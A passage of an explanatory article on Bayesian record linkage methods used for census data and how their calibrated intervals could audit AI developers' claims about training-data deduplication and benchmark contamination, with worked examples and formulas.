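# Can Bayesian record linkage, as used on census data, audit duplicate and contamination claims about AI training data?

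## What a duplicate audit has to estimate

Record linkage is the task of deciding which records, in one file or several, describe the same person or thing. Statistical agencies use it to avoid counting people twice, and companies that train AI models face a similar problem when they remove repeated pages from the text they have collected. Bayesian record linkage produces a posterior, which is a probability distribution over the possible answers given the data. An analyst can use the posterior to calculate a credible interval, such as a 95% probability that the records describe between 9,100 and 9,300 distinct people. Such intervals would help people check an AI developer's claim that it removed the duplicates from its training data, or that the data don't contain a given test, but only if 95% intervals contain the true value about 95% of the time.

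### Two census rows and two web pages

Suppose a census file has a row for Anna Kowalski, born 14 March 2002, at a student residence in Leeds, and another for Ann Kowalsky, born the same day, at a family house in Hull. Each row is a record, and the real person it describes is an entity. The two records may or may not describe the same entity. Such pairs are common. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution*, a survey of the field by Binette and Steorts (2022), explains that US universities must report their resident students while parents list the same students at home. Some pairs can't be resolved by inspection. The survey reproduces two entries from a list of people killed in El Salvador's civil war, with the same town, the same date of death and garbled versions of one name. They could be one victim, or a father and son, and an analyst can at best estimate the probability of each.

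Records that a method groups together form a cluster, and a person with only one record is a cluster of one. Comparing every record with every other is rarely feasible, since a file of a million records contains about 500 billion pairs. Analysts therefore use blocking, which means they compare only records that share some key and treat all other pairs as non-matches. When Britain's Office for National Statistics linked the 2021 census to a follow-up survey, its main key was the postcode, which had been the same in over 98% of the matched pairs from 2011 (ONS, 2022, *Linkage methods for Census 2021 in England and Wales*).

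A news agency story may appear on two newspaper sites, one of which changed the headline and cut the last paragraph. One way to measure the overlap is to list every run of five consecutive words on each page. If one page has 400 distinct runs, the other has 420, and they share 380, then together they have 440 distinct runs. Their Jaccard similarity is the shared number divided by that total, 380/440, or about 0.86. Pages this close in wording are near-duplicates, and teams that clean training text usually delete all but one. A hashing method called MinHash with banding lets them avoid comparing every pair of pages, much as blocking does for census rows.

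Precision and recall measure the quality of a set of links. If a method makes *a* correct links and *b* false ones, and misses *c* true matches, its precision is *a*/(*a* + *b*) and its recall is *a*/(*a* + *c*). Neither ratio includes the pairs that the method correctly leaves unlinked. *Data linkage in medical research* points out that ratios based on those pairs are less informative, because the pairs usually far outnumber the matches.

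### Why the claims matter

Repeating a text in the training data makes a language model more likely to reproduce it word for word. *FictionalQA* (2025) calls this the most widely confirmed result in the literature on memorization. The reproduced text can be private, and *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes an experiment in which retraining on deduplicated text significantly reduced the privacy risk.

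Duplicates also waste computing power, and the amount depends on how concentrated the repetition is. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models of 34 to 344 million parameters on text that was always 10% repeated documents. They varied only the concentration, from a large pool of documents shown a few times to a tiny pool shown thousands of times. The damage was greatest at intermediate concentrations. At the worst setting, the largest model did no better than a model trained without repeats on 67% of the compute. That percentage is a point estimate from a curve fitted to six training runs, and Chudnovsky and colleagues regard the peak at intermediate concentrations as the firmer result. An auditor who knows only that a tenth of a corpus is repetition therefore cannot tell how much compute the repetition wasted.

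*Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) puts the training data of Meta's Llama 4 models at up to 40 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), compared with about one trillion for the first Llama. At 40 trillion tokens, one percent of the data is 400 billion tokens.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that developers use to score and compare models. Contamination is the presence of those questions, or duplicates of them, in training data, and it inflates the scores. A semantic duplicate has the same content as a test question but different wording. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained models on data that included semantic duplicates of some questions from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. They mixed in the duplicates at four items per 10,000, their estimate of the natural rate. Accuracy on the benchmark's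 other questions rose by 10 to 11 percentage points. In their wider experiments, such gains mostly failed to carry over to related benchmarks, which suggests that the models had not become better at reasoning in general, although the effect varied between benchmarks.

Model documentation gives readers little help in assessing these risks. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists deduplication among its data-processing techniques but gives no error rate. Developers can also be mistaken about their own data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 at first stated that the company had trained the model on only the public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning. Anthropic then corrected this to say that the training data had also drawn on the public test puzzles, though the reported scores came from a separate set that it had not trained on. Spiesberger and colleagues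 found at least 49.5% of one benchmark's test questions verbatim in a training dataset for Olmo 3, an open model. Its developers had run a standard decontamination procedure and have since fixed the error.

### Three quantities

Clinical trial guidelines require researchers to define the quantity they want to estimate, called the estimand, before they measure anything. *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (Binette and Reiter, 2024) proposes the same for machine learning evaluations. A full definition specifies what to measure, in which population, how to collect the data and how to summarize the results. The question "How bad is the duplication?" specifies none of these, and an auditor might reasonably mean any of three things by it.

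One quantity a duplicate audit has to estimate is the probability that a given pair of documents are duplicates. A publisher, for example, may want to know whether a page in a corpus is a copy of its article.

To check a developer's claim to have removed the duplicates, an audit has to estimate how many distinct items the collection holds, or equivalently how many surplus copies remain. The result is a number with an interval around it, and it covers only what is in the file. A census also misses people, so ONS estimates both omissions and duplication before it publishes population totals.

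To check a claim that a benchmark is absent from the training data, an audit has to estimate the fraction of the benchmark's questions that have at least one duplicate in the corpus. A question with a thousand copies counts the same as a question with one. The measured fraction depends on the definition of a duplicate and on how thorough the search is. Spiesberger and colleagues found that it grew as they checked more candidate texts per question.

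A method that estimates one of these quantities well may estimate another badly, or even the same quantity badly on a larger file. If a method wrongly links one in a million non-matching pairs, it will make about half a false link on average in a test file of 1,000 records, which has 499,500 pairs. In a file of a million records, it will make about 500,000. Binette and Reiter show that a combined precision-and-recall score from a small test set can be biased and unreliable for choosing the better of two linkage methods.

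### Accurate links and wrong totals

A file of 10,000 records might describe 9,000 people, of whom 8,000 have one record and 1,000 have two. Suppose a linkage method declares 800 pairs to be matches and 776 of them are correct, a precision of 97%. Subtracting 800 from 10,000 gives an estimate of 9,200 people, with a 95% interval of 9,170 to 9,230 that reflects uncertainty about borderline pairs. The true count is 170 below the bottom of that interval. The method made 24 false links and missed 224 true ones, and the interval didn't account for the missed links because the model had classified those pairs as clear non-matches.

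The arithmetic behind this is general. Write *T* for the number of true matching pairs and *D* for the number a method declares. The correct links equal precision times *D*, and they also equal recall times *T*, so

*D* / *T* = recall / precision.

In the example, recall is 77.6% and precision is 97%. Dividing recall by precision gives 0.8, so the method reports 800 duplicate pairs when there are 1,000. The number of pairs is correct only when precision and recall are equal, as *Estimating the Performance of Entity Resolution Algorithms* (2022) notes in its study of patent records. High precision alone does not limit the error in the total.

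A method is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. One miss is little evidence against a method, since even a calibrated 95% interval misses one time in twenty. But across a hundred files with known answers, about 95 of the method's intervals should contain the true value. If only 60 do, the method is overconfident, however accurate its links are. A method with much poorer data could get a third of its links wrong and still be calibrated, provided its intervals are wide enough.

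A real case with almost the same precision shows how uncertain a count can be when recall is unknown. To link the 2021 census to health records, ONS (2023), in its *Census 2021 to Personal Demographics Service linkage report*, removed 1,073,960 records as duplicates from a file of 58.6 million. Clerks reviewed a sample of 2,982, from which ONS estimated a precision of 96.93%, with a 95% interval of 93.62% to 98.57%. That implies about 33,000 mistaken removals, with a range of 15,000 to 69,000. ONS gave no recall figure for this step. If recall had been 97%, the missed duplicates would have almost exactly offset the mistaken removals. If it had been 80%, about 260,000 duplicates would have stayed in the file, and the count of distinct people would have been about 227,000 too high. ONS estimates the population by other means, so these errors did not affect the official totals.

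High precision and recall over pairs can still be misleading when clusters differ in size, as they do on the web. Suppose a small corpus contains 100 copies of one page and two copies each of 99 other pages. The large cluster contains 4,950 matching pairs, and the small ones contain 99 in total. A method that finds the large cluster but misses all the small ones has 100% precision and 98% recall over pairs, yet it counts 199 distinct pages where there are 100. *A Practioner's Guide to Evaluating Entity Resolution Results* (2015) warns that a mistake about two single records barely affects pairwise scores, while an error in splitting or merging a large cluster dominates them.

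Errors cancel out in a large file when they are independent and unbiased. Suppose a model assigns a match probability of 0.6 to each of 10,000 doubtful pairs. The expected number of matches is 6,000, and if the pairs are independent the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 49, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 5,900 to 6,100. If 55% of such pairs are really matches, the true number is 5,500, about ten standard deviations below the estimate. The difference between 0.55 and 0.6 would hardly matter for a single pair, but over thousands of pairs the random error shrinks relative to the total and the shared error does not.

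Shared errors have ordinary causes. Women who change their surname on marriage are easier to miss, as are people who move, and *Challenges in administrative data linkage for research* reports that data quality varies with age, sex, ethnicity and health. Bias therefore depends on how the errors are distributed as well as on how many there are, according to *Reflections on modern methods*, a paper on linkage error in epidemiology. *Evaluating bias due to data linkage error in electronic healthcare records* simulated the effect on infection rates in children's intensive care units. Random linkage errors affected two units equally and barely changed the estimated difference between them, but errors concentrated in one hospital inflated it. Across the simulations, the bias in this difference reached 38% when the match rate was 70%.

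### What "well enough" means

In *Quality Control and Quality Assurance Strategy*, Shipsey and Edwards (2021) set targets of more than 99.9% precision and more than 99.75% recall for linking the 2021 census to its follow-up survey, because the population estimates based on those links are sensitive to matching errors. They also planned to sample enough unmatched records to be 95% confident of having met the recall target.

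*The Proposed Duplication Calibration Method for the 2021 Census* (Hammond and Naprta, 2022) describes a rule for how long to keep searching when estimating the number of duplicates in the census. Staff draw random records from a population group and search the whole census for second copies until they have found 102 duplicates. If that takes *n* records, the estimated duplicate rate is 101/(*n* − 1). Its relative error is roughly one over the square root of the number of duplicates found, so finding 102 brings it just under 10%. If the last duplicate turned up at record 20,401, the estimate would be 0.5%, with a 95% interval of about 0.4% to 0.6%. That interval covers only sampling error. Duplicates that the search can't recognize make the estimate too low however many records staff draw, so the rule needs very accurate matching.

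Both requirements can also apply to an audit of training data. Its stated error rates must hold when tested against known answers, and its intervals must be narrow enough to change a reader's verdict on the claim. If a developer says that fewer than 1% of its documents are duplicates, a calibrated interval of 0.4% to 0.6% supports the claim and one of 2% to 3% refutes it. A calibrated interval of 0.2% to 5% does neither. A narrow interval from an overconfident method is worse, because it may lead the reader to the wrong verdict.

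Claims that a benchmark is absent from the training data need the same care. Suppose an auditor draws 300 questions at random from a large benchmark, searches the training data for each and finds none. A common rule, which ONS also used in its checks, divides three by the sample size to get an upper 95% bound on the share of questions that are contaminated, which here is 1%. The bound assumes that the search finds every duplicate. If it detects only half of the contaminated questions, the bound rises to 2%, and if it detects only a tenth, the bound rises to 10%.

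## How Bayesian record linkage represents uncertain identity

Two records, one for Anna Kowalski in Leeds and one for Ann Kowalsky in Hull, have the same date of birth. To estimate the probability that they describe one person, an analyst has to decide how much each agreement counts for a match and how much each disagreement counts against it. The basic arithmetic dates from 1959, and Bayesian models still use it. These models also estimate thousands of possible matches together and keep the results consistent with each other, so an analyst can put an interval around a total.

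### Weighing one pair of records

In 1959 Howard Newcombe and colleagues used a computer to link 34,138 birth records from British Columbia to 114,471 marriage records. As Binette and Steorts recount, they first grouped the records by Soundex, a code made of a name's first letter and three digits. Names that sound alike often share a code. For example, Ayad and Ayot both become A300. For pairs with the same code, they calculated how much more probable the records' pattern of agreement was if they described one couple than if they described two. They linked the pairs that scored above a threshold. They found about 98.3% of the true matches, and about 0.7% of their links were false.

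Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter gave the method a formal theory in 1969. For each field, *m* is the probability that a matching pair of records agrees, and *u* is the probability that a non-matching pair agrees. A surname might have an *m* of 0.95, because 5% of people have a misspelled or changed surname in one of the files. It might have a *u* of 0.002, because one in 500 pairs of different people share a surname. Agreement on surname is then 0.95/0.002, or 475, times as probable for a match as for a non-match. When a field disagrees, the ratio is (1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*). If errors in one field are independent of errors in another, the ratios multiply.

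The calculation below compares two records with the same surname, first name and sex but different birth years. Each weight is the natural logarithm of its ratio, so adding the weights is equivalent to multiplying the ratios.

| Field | Outcome | Probability for a match | Probability for a non-match | Ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | agrees | 0.95 | 0.002 | 475 | 6.16 |
| First name | agrees | 0.90 | 0.01 | 90 | 4.50 |
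| Birth year | disagrees | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.153 | −1.88 |
| Sex | agrees | 0.99 | 0.5 | 1.98 | 0.68 |
| All four | | 0.127 | 0.0000098 | about 13,000 | 9.47 |

Whether a ratio of 13,000 is enough depends on how rare matches are. Two files of 500,000 people form 250 billion pairs. If the files have 400,000 people in common, the prior odds that a random pair matches are 1.6 in a million. Multiplying the prior odds by the ratio gives the posterior odds:

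0.0000016 × 13,000 ≈ 0.021, which is a probability of about 2%.

Counting pairs gives the same answer. About 12.7% of the 400,000 matching pairs, or 51,000, would show this pattern. Only one in 100,000 non-matching pairs would show it, but there are so many non-matching pairs that 2.45 million would.

If the same two records are in a block of 1,000 by 1,000 records that contains 800 true links, the prior odds are about 800 in a million, the posterior odds are about 10 to 1, and the probability that they are a true link is about 91%. The two people are the same, but the block has removed most of the strangers who might have agreed by chance.

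The 91% depends on two assumptions that an analyst should check. The first is that blocking separated no true match, because 500 such blocks would contain all 400,000 links. The second is that *u* is the same inside the block as outside. If the blocks are postcodes, relatives live in the same block, and chance agreement on surname is more common. Raising *u* for surnames from 0.002 to 0.02 lowers the ratio to about 1,300 and the probability to about 51%.

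Fellegi and Sunter proposed two thresholds for the weight. An analyst links the pairs above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one, and sends the rest to clerks. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for any chosen rates of false links and missed matches, no other rule leaves the clerks fewer pairs to review.

The proof assumes that *m* and *u* are known, but agencies rarely have correctly linked files to measure them from. In the 1980s William Winkler and Matthew Jaro separately used the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm to estimate them from unlabelled pairs. EM starts from guesses for *m* and *u* and calculates a match probability for every pair. It then re-estimates *m* and *u* with those probabilities as weights, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. Sadinle (2016), in *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage*, points out that this procedure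 finds two groups of pairs even when the files have nobody in common. In Winkler's experience at the US Census Bureau, EM works well when matches make up more than 5% of the pairs, the two groups are well separated, typing errors are few and there are enough fields to compensate for an error in any one. The block above is far below the 5% level, with matches making up 0.08% of its pairs.

Benjamin Tepping had suggested a more direct approach in 1968. Four fields that either agree or disagree produce 16 possible patterns. Clerks can review a sample of pairs with each pattern, and the share that are matches is an estimate of that pattern's match probability. This doesn't require the fields to be independent, and it would show whether pairs with a stated probability of 91% match 91% of the time.

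### Why pair probabilities can't simply be added up

Match probabilities for each pair of records don't alone give an estimate of how many people there are. In Sadinle's example, one file has a record for John Doe, born in 1990, with the day and month missing. The other file has a John M. Doe, a John H. Doe and a John G. Doe, all born in 1990. If neither file contains duplicates, the first record can match at most one of the three.

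If a pairwise calculation gives each of the three pairs a probability of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, the probabilities add up to 2.7 expected links for a record that can have only one. We can correct this by keeping the same odds but allowing only the four possible outcomes, with a weight of 9 for each of the three links and 1 for no link. The weights sum to 28, so each link has a probability of 9/28, or 32%. The record's expected contribution to the total number of links falls from 2.7 to 27/28, or 0.96.

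Groups of three or more records create another constraint. If records A and B describe the same person, and B and C describe the same person, then A and C must too, and the match probabilities have to reflect this. If A matches B with probability 0.9 and B matches C with probability 0.9, both matches hold at least 80% of the time, so A must match C with a probability of at least 0.8. A pairwise method might still give A and C a probability of 0.1 if B is a garbled record halfway between them. No probability distribution over the possible groupings of the records produces all three of those probabilities, so they can't give a correct expected number of people.

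Analysts can repair such contradictions afterwards. When Jaro matched a 1985 test census of Tampa, Florida, to a follow-up survey, he chose the one-to-one set of links with the highest total weight and then discarded the weak ones. This produces a single consistent set of links, but no measure of how probable the alternatives were.

### Treating the whole matching as the unknown

Sadinle's model avoids the repair by treating the entire set of links as one unknown quantity. For each record in the second file, a list *Z* holds either the number of its partner in the first file or a code for no partner. No two records may have the same partner. The model keeps the probabilities *m* and *u* for each field but treats them as unknown too, and it allows several levels of partial agreement where needed.

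The prior gives each record in the second file some probability of having a partner in the first. That probability has a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1. An analyst who knows roughly how much the files overlap can set the beta distribution accordingly. Given which records have partners, every possible way of assigning those partners is equally likely.

Listing all the matchings is impossible except in tiny files, since even two files of ten records each allow about 235 million. Bayesian analysts instead draw matchings at random, so that each one turns up in proportion to its posterior probability. They usually use Gibbs sampling, which redraws one unknown at a time while holding the others fixed. The analyst discards the early draws, called burn-in, and the remaining draws approximate the posterior.

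Sadinle's sampler starts with no links and alternates between two steps. It draws new values of *m* and *u* from the agreement counts among currently linked and unlinked pairs. Then it goes through the second file and redraws each record's partner. Any free record in the first file gets a weight equal to its Fellegi–Sunter ratio. Having no partner gets the weight

(*n*₁ − *k*)(*n*₂ − *k* − 1 + *β*) / (*k* + *α*),

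where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the files, *k* is the number of other records that currently have partners, and *α* and *β* are the parameters of the beta prior.

In the earlier block of 1,000 by 1,000 records, with *α* and *β* set to 1, the weight for no partner is 201 × 201/800, or about 50, if 799 other records have partners. A candidate without a partner, with a ratio of 13,000 and no other likely match competing with it, then has a probability of 99.6%. This is higher than the 91% from the pairwise calculation because most of the records that could have agreed by chance already have partners. If the candidate is already another record's partner, its probability is zero. If only nine other records have partners, the weight for no partner rises to about 98,000, and the probability for the same unpartnered candidate is only 12%.

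A prior that makes all matchings equally likely gives "no partner" a weight of 1 however small the overlap between the files is, even though it looks more neutral. Under this prior, the candidate would be a near-certain match in both cases. Sadinle reports that it produces more false matches when the files have few people in common.

Someone who needs one linked file can extract it from the posterior by assigning a loss to each kind of mistake. If a false link and a missed link each have a loss of 1, and linking to the wrong person when the right one is available has a loss of 2, it is best to link two records only when the probability that they match exceeds one half. None of the three John Does reaches that, so the linked file leaves this record unlinked, although the probability that one of them is correct is 96%. Over many such records, a count taken from the linked file would be too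 low, so an auditor who needs a total should calculate it from the posterior. Sadinle also lets the analyst set a loss for leaving a record undecided, so that clerks can review it.

### Records as distorted copies of people

A one-to-one model assumes that neither file contains duplicates, so it suits a census and a follow-up survey that meet this condition, but it can't find duplicates within a file. *A Bayesian Approach to Graphical Record Linkage and De-duplication* (Steorts, Hall and Fienberg, 2013) removes the one-to-one restriction by linking records to people instead of to each other. The model includes a set of unobserved individuals, each with a true value for every field, and assigns each record to one of them. Two records match when they are assigned to the same individual, so if A matches B and B matches C, A also matches C. The same structure handles several files at once.

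In this model, a record is a copy of a person's true values with some errors. Each field has a probability of distortion, and a distorted field contains a random value instead of the true one. If one person in 500 has a particular surname and the distortion probability is 2.5%, two records of one person both show that surname with probability of about 0.002 × 0.975², and two records of different people both show it with probability 0.002². The ratio is 0.975²/0.002, or 475, the same figure as in the worked pair. For a surname that one person in 100,000 has, the ratio is about 95,000. The model therefore gives more weight to agreement on rare names without a separate rule, whereas Fellegi and Sunter had to build this into their comparisons by hand.

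The original version treated every field as a category, so Kowalsky was no more likely than Smith as an error for Kowalski. *Entity Resolution with Empirically Motivated Priors* (Steorts, 2014) fixes this with a model called blink. If a name is distorted, the probability of each replacement is proportional to its frequency in the data times exp(−*c* × distance), where the distance measures how different the two spellings are and *c* is a constant that the analyst chooses. Blink also uses the observed frequency of each value as the prior for people's true values, so the analyst does not have to invent a prior for names. Using the data twice in this way is standard in empirical Bayes, but it ignores uncertainty in those frequencies.

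The likelihood in Sadinle's comparison model contains only the results of comparing fields, so an analyst can choose almost any measure of similarity without explaining how errors arise. But two files of 1,000 records produce a million comparisons, and the model treats them as independent once the matching is known, even though one misspelled name affects a thousand of them. Latent-entity models avoid this repetition by describing the 2,000 records directly, but they need an explicit account of how true values turn into recorded ones. For example, a surname that changes on marriage doesn't resemble a typing error, but blink can treat it only as a distortion with an improbable replacement.

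These models also need a prior on how records divide among people. Steorts and colleagues made every pattern of pointers equally likely, which strongly favors a narrow range of totals. If 10,000 records each point at random to one of 10,000 possible people, the expected number who receive at least one record is 10,000 × (1 − 1/*e*), or about 6,320, with a standard deviation of about 31. Before seeing any data, the model therefore puts almost all its probability on a total between 6,200 and 6,450 people. A true total of 9,000 would be more than 80 standard deviations above the expected number. Informative fields can outweigh this prior, but weak ones may not, and statisticians have since developed priors for files in which most people have only a few records.

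### How d-blink works

Blink compares every record with every possible person, so it is too slow for census files. Marchant, Kaplan and colleagues (2019), in *d-blink*, extended it to run on many processors and used it on 1,050,000 census and social security records from Wyoming. Like other generative models, d-blink is a description of how a computer could have produced the data:

1. Create a fixed number of entities. Give each one a true value for every attribute, such as name, birth year and sex, using the frequencies in the records.
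2. Assign each entity to a block according to its true values. Marchant and colleagues divide the possible values roughly in half again and again, for instance by sex and then by birth year.
3. For each file and attribute, draw a distortion probability from a beta distribution.
4. For each record, choose a block with probability proportional to the number of entities in it, and then choose one of those entities at random.
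5. For each attribute of the record, decide at random whether to distort it. If not, copy the entity's value. If so, draw a replacement that favours common values and, for names, similar spellings.
6. Delete some of the record's values at random, to represent missing data.

With the settings Marchant and colleagues used, a distorted Kowalski is about 440 times as likely to become Kowalsky as to become Smith, after allowing for how common each name is. The difference is smaller for short names, because one letter is a larger share of the name. Anna is only about five times as likely to become Ann as to become an unrelated name.

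Inference runs this process backwards. The sampler knows only the records and has to draw the entities, links, blocks and distortions that could have led to them. It starts by giving each record its own entity with identical values, and each iteration then has four steps:

1. Redraw the distortion probabilities. If a file has 10,000 birth years and the current state marks 300 of them as distorted, the new probability will be close to 3%.
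2. Redraw each record's link, considering only the entities in its current block. If the state marks a record's birth year as undistorted, entities with a different birth year are impossible. The remaining candidates compete on how well they account for the distorted values.
3. Redraw each entity's true values from the records that link to it, and work out its block again. An entity whose block has changed moves to the new one and takes its records with it.
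4. Redraw the marks that show which values are distorted. A value that differs from the entity's must be distorted. A value that agrees is probably a true copy, but it could be a coincidence.

Step 3 ignores the distortion marks because the sampler would rarely move if it used them. For example, if a record's birth year were marked "undistorted", its entity would have to keep exactly that birth year. The sampler redraws the marks afterwards. This variant of Gibbs sampling is called partially collapsed.

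The blocks are part of the random state, so they change from one iteration to the next. A woman might have two records, one giving her birth year as 1961 and the other, mistakenly, as 1916. The records start in different blocks and can't link. If the distortion probability is 1%, an entity with a single record takes on a birth year other than the recorded one about once every hundred iterations. Eventually the entity for the 1916 record gets a true birth year in the same block as 1961 and moves there with its record. In the next iteration, the record can link to the woman's other entity. Ordinary blocking would keep the two records apart permanently, so their match would have a probability of zero in every interval.

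Marchant and colleagues proved that adding the blocks leaves blink's posterior for the links unchanged. The main step is to multiply two probabilities. If a block contains *s* of the *E* entities, the model assigns a record to the block with probability *s*/*E* and then to a given entity in it with probability 1/*s*. The product is 1/*E* whatever the block's size, the same as without blocks. In a population of 1,000, an entity in a block of 100 has probability 100/1,000 × 1/100, and an entity in a block of 900 has probability 900/1,000 × 1/900, both of which equal 1/1,000. The choice of blocks therefore affects how fast the sampler runs but not the distribution it converges to.

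The proof requires that no values are missing and that the prior on distortion is the same for every attribute. d-blink also uses an approximation to save memory, treating very different spellings as equally different. The result also assumes that the sampler runs long enough. The sampler was slow to settle on files of North Carolina voters, so Marchant and colleagues discarded the first 210,000 iterations, compared with 10,000 for their other datasets.

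d-blink was designed to run faster than blink. On a synthetic file of 10,000 records, blink had not converged after 11 hours, while d-blink took 100 seconds even with blocking switched off. That gain came from more efficient calculations within each step. On a larger file, splitting the work into blocks increased the speed almost in proportion to the number of blocks, up to 16.

### From many linkages to one interval

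Each state that the sampler visits assigns every record to an entity, without contradictions. To estimate a quantity, an analyst calculates it separately for each of, say, 1,000 draws. The same draws can provide all three quantities that a duplicate audit might need. The probability that two records match is the share of draws that assign them to the same entity. The number of distinct people, counted as entities with at least one record, varies slightly from draw to draw, as does the share of records in one file with a match in another. For a 95% credible interval for either, the analyst sorts the 1,000 values and removes the lowest 25 and the highest 25.

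Statisticians call this propagation because uncertainty about the links carries through to the result. It lets them reach conclusions about whole groups of records, which they can't do with pairwise scores. Steorts and colleagues looked up one man's 1982 record in a survey of elderly Americans with waves in 1982, 1989 and 1994. In 99.5% of the draws, that record was linked to the same two records, one from 1989 and one from 1994. The survey's identifiers confirmed that all three records belonged to the same man.

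The estimated total for that survey was less accurate. The posterior mean was 35,992 people, with a standard deviation of 19, but the count from the identifiers was 34,945. Steorts and colleagues think the most likely cause was people moving between states, since state was one of only a few fields and the model treated a move as an error in the data. Every draw used the same model of errors, so the variation between draws couldn't reveal that the model was wrong.

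Some quantities would be uncertain even if every link were correct. A regression on linked data, for example, has ordinary sampling error as well. Donald Rubin's rules for combining results, developed for surveys with missing answers, account for both. The analyst creates *M* linked files from *M* draws and runs the regression on each. The estimate is the average of the results, and its variance is

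*T* = *W* + (1 + 1/*M*)*B*,

where *W* is the average of the variances from the separate regressions and *B* is the variance of the estimates between files. If five files give slopes of 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2, each with a standard error of 0.1, then *W* is 0.01 and *B* is 0.025. The total variance is 0.04, so the combined standard error is 0.2. An analyst who used only one of the files would have reported half of that.

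Bayesian record linkage can still greatly understate uncertainty, as Hu and Reiter (2025) found in *Regression Analysis After Bipartite Bayesian Record Linkage*. They simulated pairs of files with 500 records each, linked them with Sadinle's model using first name, last name, age and occupation, and estimated a regression slope whose true value was 3. They repeated each scenario 500 times. In one of the hardest, half of the records had a true match, three of the four fields in each record contained errors, and the regression relationship was strong. Intervals that should have contained the true slope 90% of the time did so only 40% of the time.

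The cause was a bias that all the draws shared. A false link joins one person's predictor to another person's outcome, and the two are unrelated. If 30% of the links in every draw are false, each slope will be about 30% too small, and averaging over the draws can't correct that. The model had drawn its links without using the regression variables, so it could not detect the mismatches. Hu and Reiter then treated each linked file as a mixture of true and false links and gave less weight to pairs that didn't fit the regression. Coverage came close to 90% in all scenarios, in part because the intervals were wider. When the relationship was weak, the method needed some links known in advance to be correct.

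This result applies only partly to counts, because false links and missed links can offset each other in a total. If the posterior over linkages is calibrated, the interval for the count will be too, but a regression can still go wrong.

### What the interval depends on

If we simulate files by drawing the true identities from the prior and the records from the model, 95% credible intervals are guaranteed to contain the true count in 95% of those files. Real files don't arise that way, so calibration on them depends on how well the following assumptions hold.

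- Errors in different fields are independent. Someone who marries may change surname and address together. If 5% of matching pairs disagree on each field, a model that assumes independence expects 0.25% to disagree on both. If the true figure is 3%, it will treat such pairs as twelve times rarer than they are and miss many of them. Binette and Steorts describe a comparison by Xu and colleagues in which modelling this dependence improved accuracy when the fields were poor at telling people apart, and made little difference when they were good at it.
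- Error rates are the same for everyone in a file. Both Sadinle's *m* and d-blink's distortion probabilities are averages, so a group with more errors than average will have more missed links than the model expects.
- Values go missing for reasons unrelated to what they would have shown. Sadinle's model and d-blink both skip missing fields on this basis.
- The structure fits the files. In a one-to-one model, a duplicate within one file has nowhere to go, and the model has to count it as another person.
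- The priors are reasonable. On the synthetic file of 10,000 records, Marchant and colleagues changed only the strength of the prior on distortion, and the estimated number of people moved from 17% too low to less than 2% too low. The credible intervals for their datasets were narrow by comparison.
- No true match is impossible from the start. If an analyst blocks the records before fitting the model, the interval omits every match that the blocking separated.
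- The sampler has run for long enough. A chain that is stuck near one grouping produces draws that resemble each other, and the interval will be too narrow even if the model is right.

An analyst can test the last of these by starting several chains from different groupings and comparing their totals. For most of the others, the most reliable test uses a file in which someone already knows which records belong to the same person.

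## Theoretical limits on recovering identities

Some limits on record linkage apply to every method, and an analyst can calculate them from the number of records and the information in their fields before seeing any data. These limits restrict how many links can be correct, but an interval around a total may still be calibrated even when many of the links are wrong.

### Chance agreement in large files

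A file of *N* records contains *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, or about *N*²/2. If the records of two different people agree on every compared field with probability *q*, linking all the pairs that agree produces about *qN*²/2 false links. When *q* is 1 in *N*, that is about one false link for every two records. An accurate count therefore requires chance agreement to be far rarer than 1 in *N*.

The table applies this to one million records and to 80 million, roughly the population of Germany. The last two rows use the chance agreement rates from the earlier example pair (0.002 for surname, 0.01 for first name and 0.5 for sex), with birth dates spread evenly over 80 years.

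| | 1 million records | 80 million records |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 500 billion | 3,200 trillion |
| False links if chance agreement is 1 in *N* | 500,000 | 40 million |
| Chance agreement needed to keep false links below 1% of records | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 4 billion |
| False links from agreement on names, sex and full date of birth | 170 | 1.1 million |
| False links from agreement on names, sex, and month and year of birth | 5,200 | 33 million |

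A rule that is almost harmless in the smaller file makes over a million false links in the larger one. As the last row shows, a method that ignores the day of birth, to avoid missing people whose day was mistyped, makes about 30 times as many false links. Blocking on one of these fields doesn't remove any false links, because two people who agree on every field share a block.

If a file is ten times as large, chance agreement must be ten times rarer. Adding one independent field that agrees by chance one time in ten achieves this, so the number of fields need only grow with the logarithm of the number of records.

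### When accurate linkage is impossible

Johndrow, Lum and Dunson (2018), in *Theoretical limits of microclustering for record linkage*, studied how accurate linkage can be in conditions that favor the analyst. They concluded that accurate linkage is effectively impossible unless there are few entities relative to the number of records, or the records of different entities are extremely well separated.

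The simplest case has no errors in the data. Two complete lists of a population share only one field, the person's full name, and the analyst has to pair each person's two records. If 50 people are named John Smith, the analyst can only pair their records at random. Each pair has a 1 in 50 chance of being right, so the expected number of correct pairs is one. With 500 John Smiths, it is still one. The expected share of correct pairs is therefore the number of distinct names divided by the number of people.

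Johndrow and colleagues used US Census Bureau name frequencies to estimate this share at 89% for Wyoming, 45% for California and 28% for the whole country. They assumed that first names and surnames are independent, and any dependence would tend to lower the figures. Luck makes almost no difference at this scale, since the probability of getting more than 29% right for the whole country is below 10⁻⁵¹.

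Their second case gives every entity a different true value but adds measurement error. The entities sit at equal distances along a line of fixed length, and each record shows its entity's position plus a random error from a normal distribution. The analyst knows all the true positions and the size of the typical error, and assigns each record to the nearest entity. The assignment is correct when the error is smaller than half the gap between neighbors, which has probability

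2Φ(*δ*/2*σ*) − 1,

where *δ* is the gap, *σ* is the standard deviation of the errors and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

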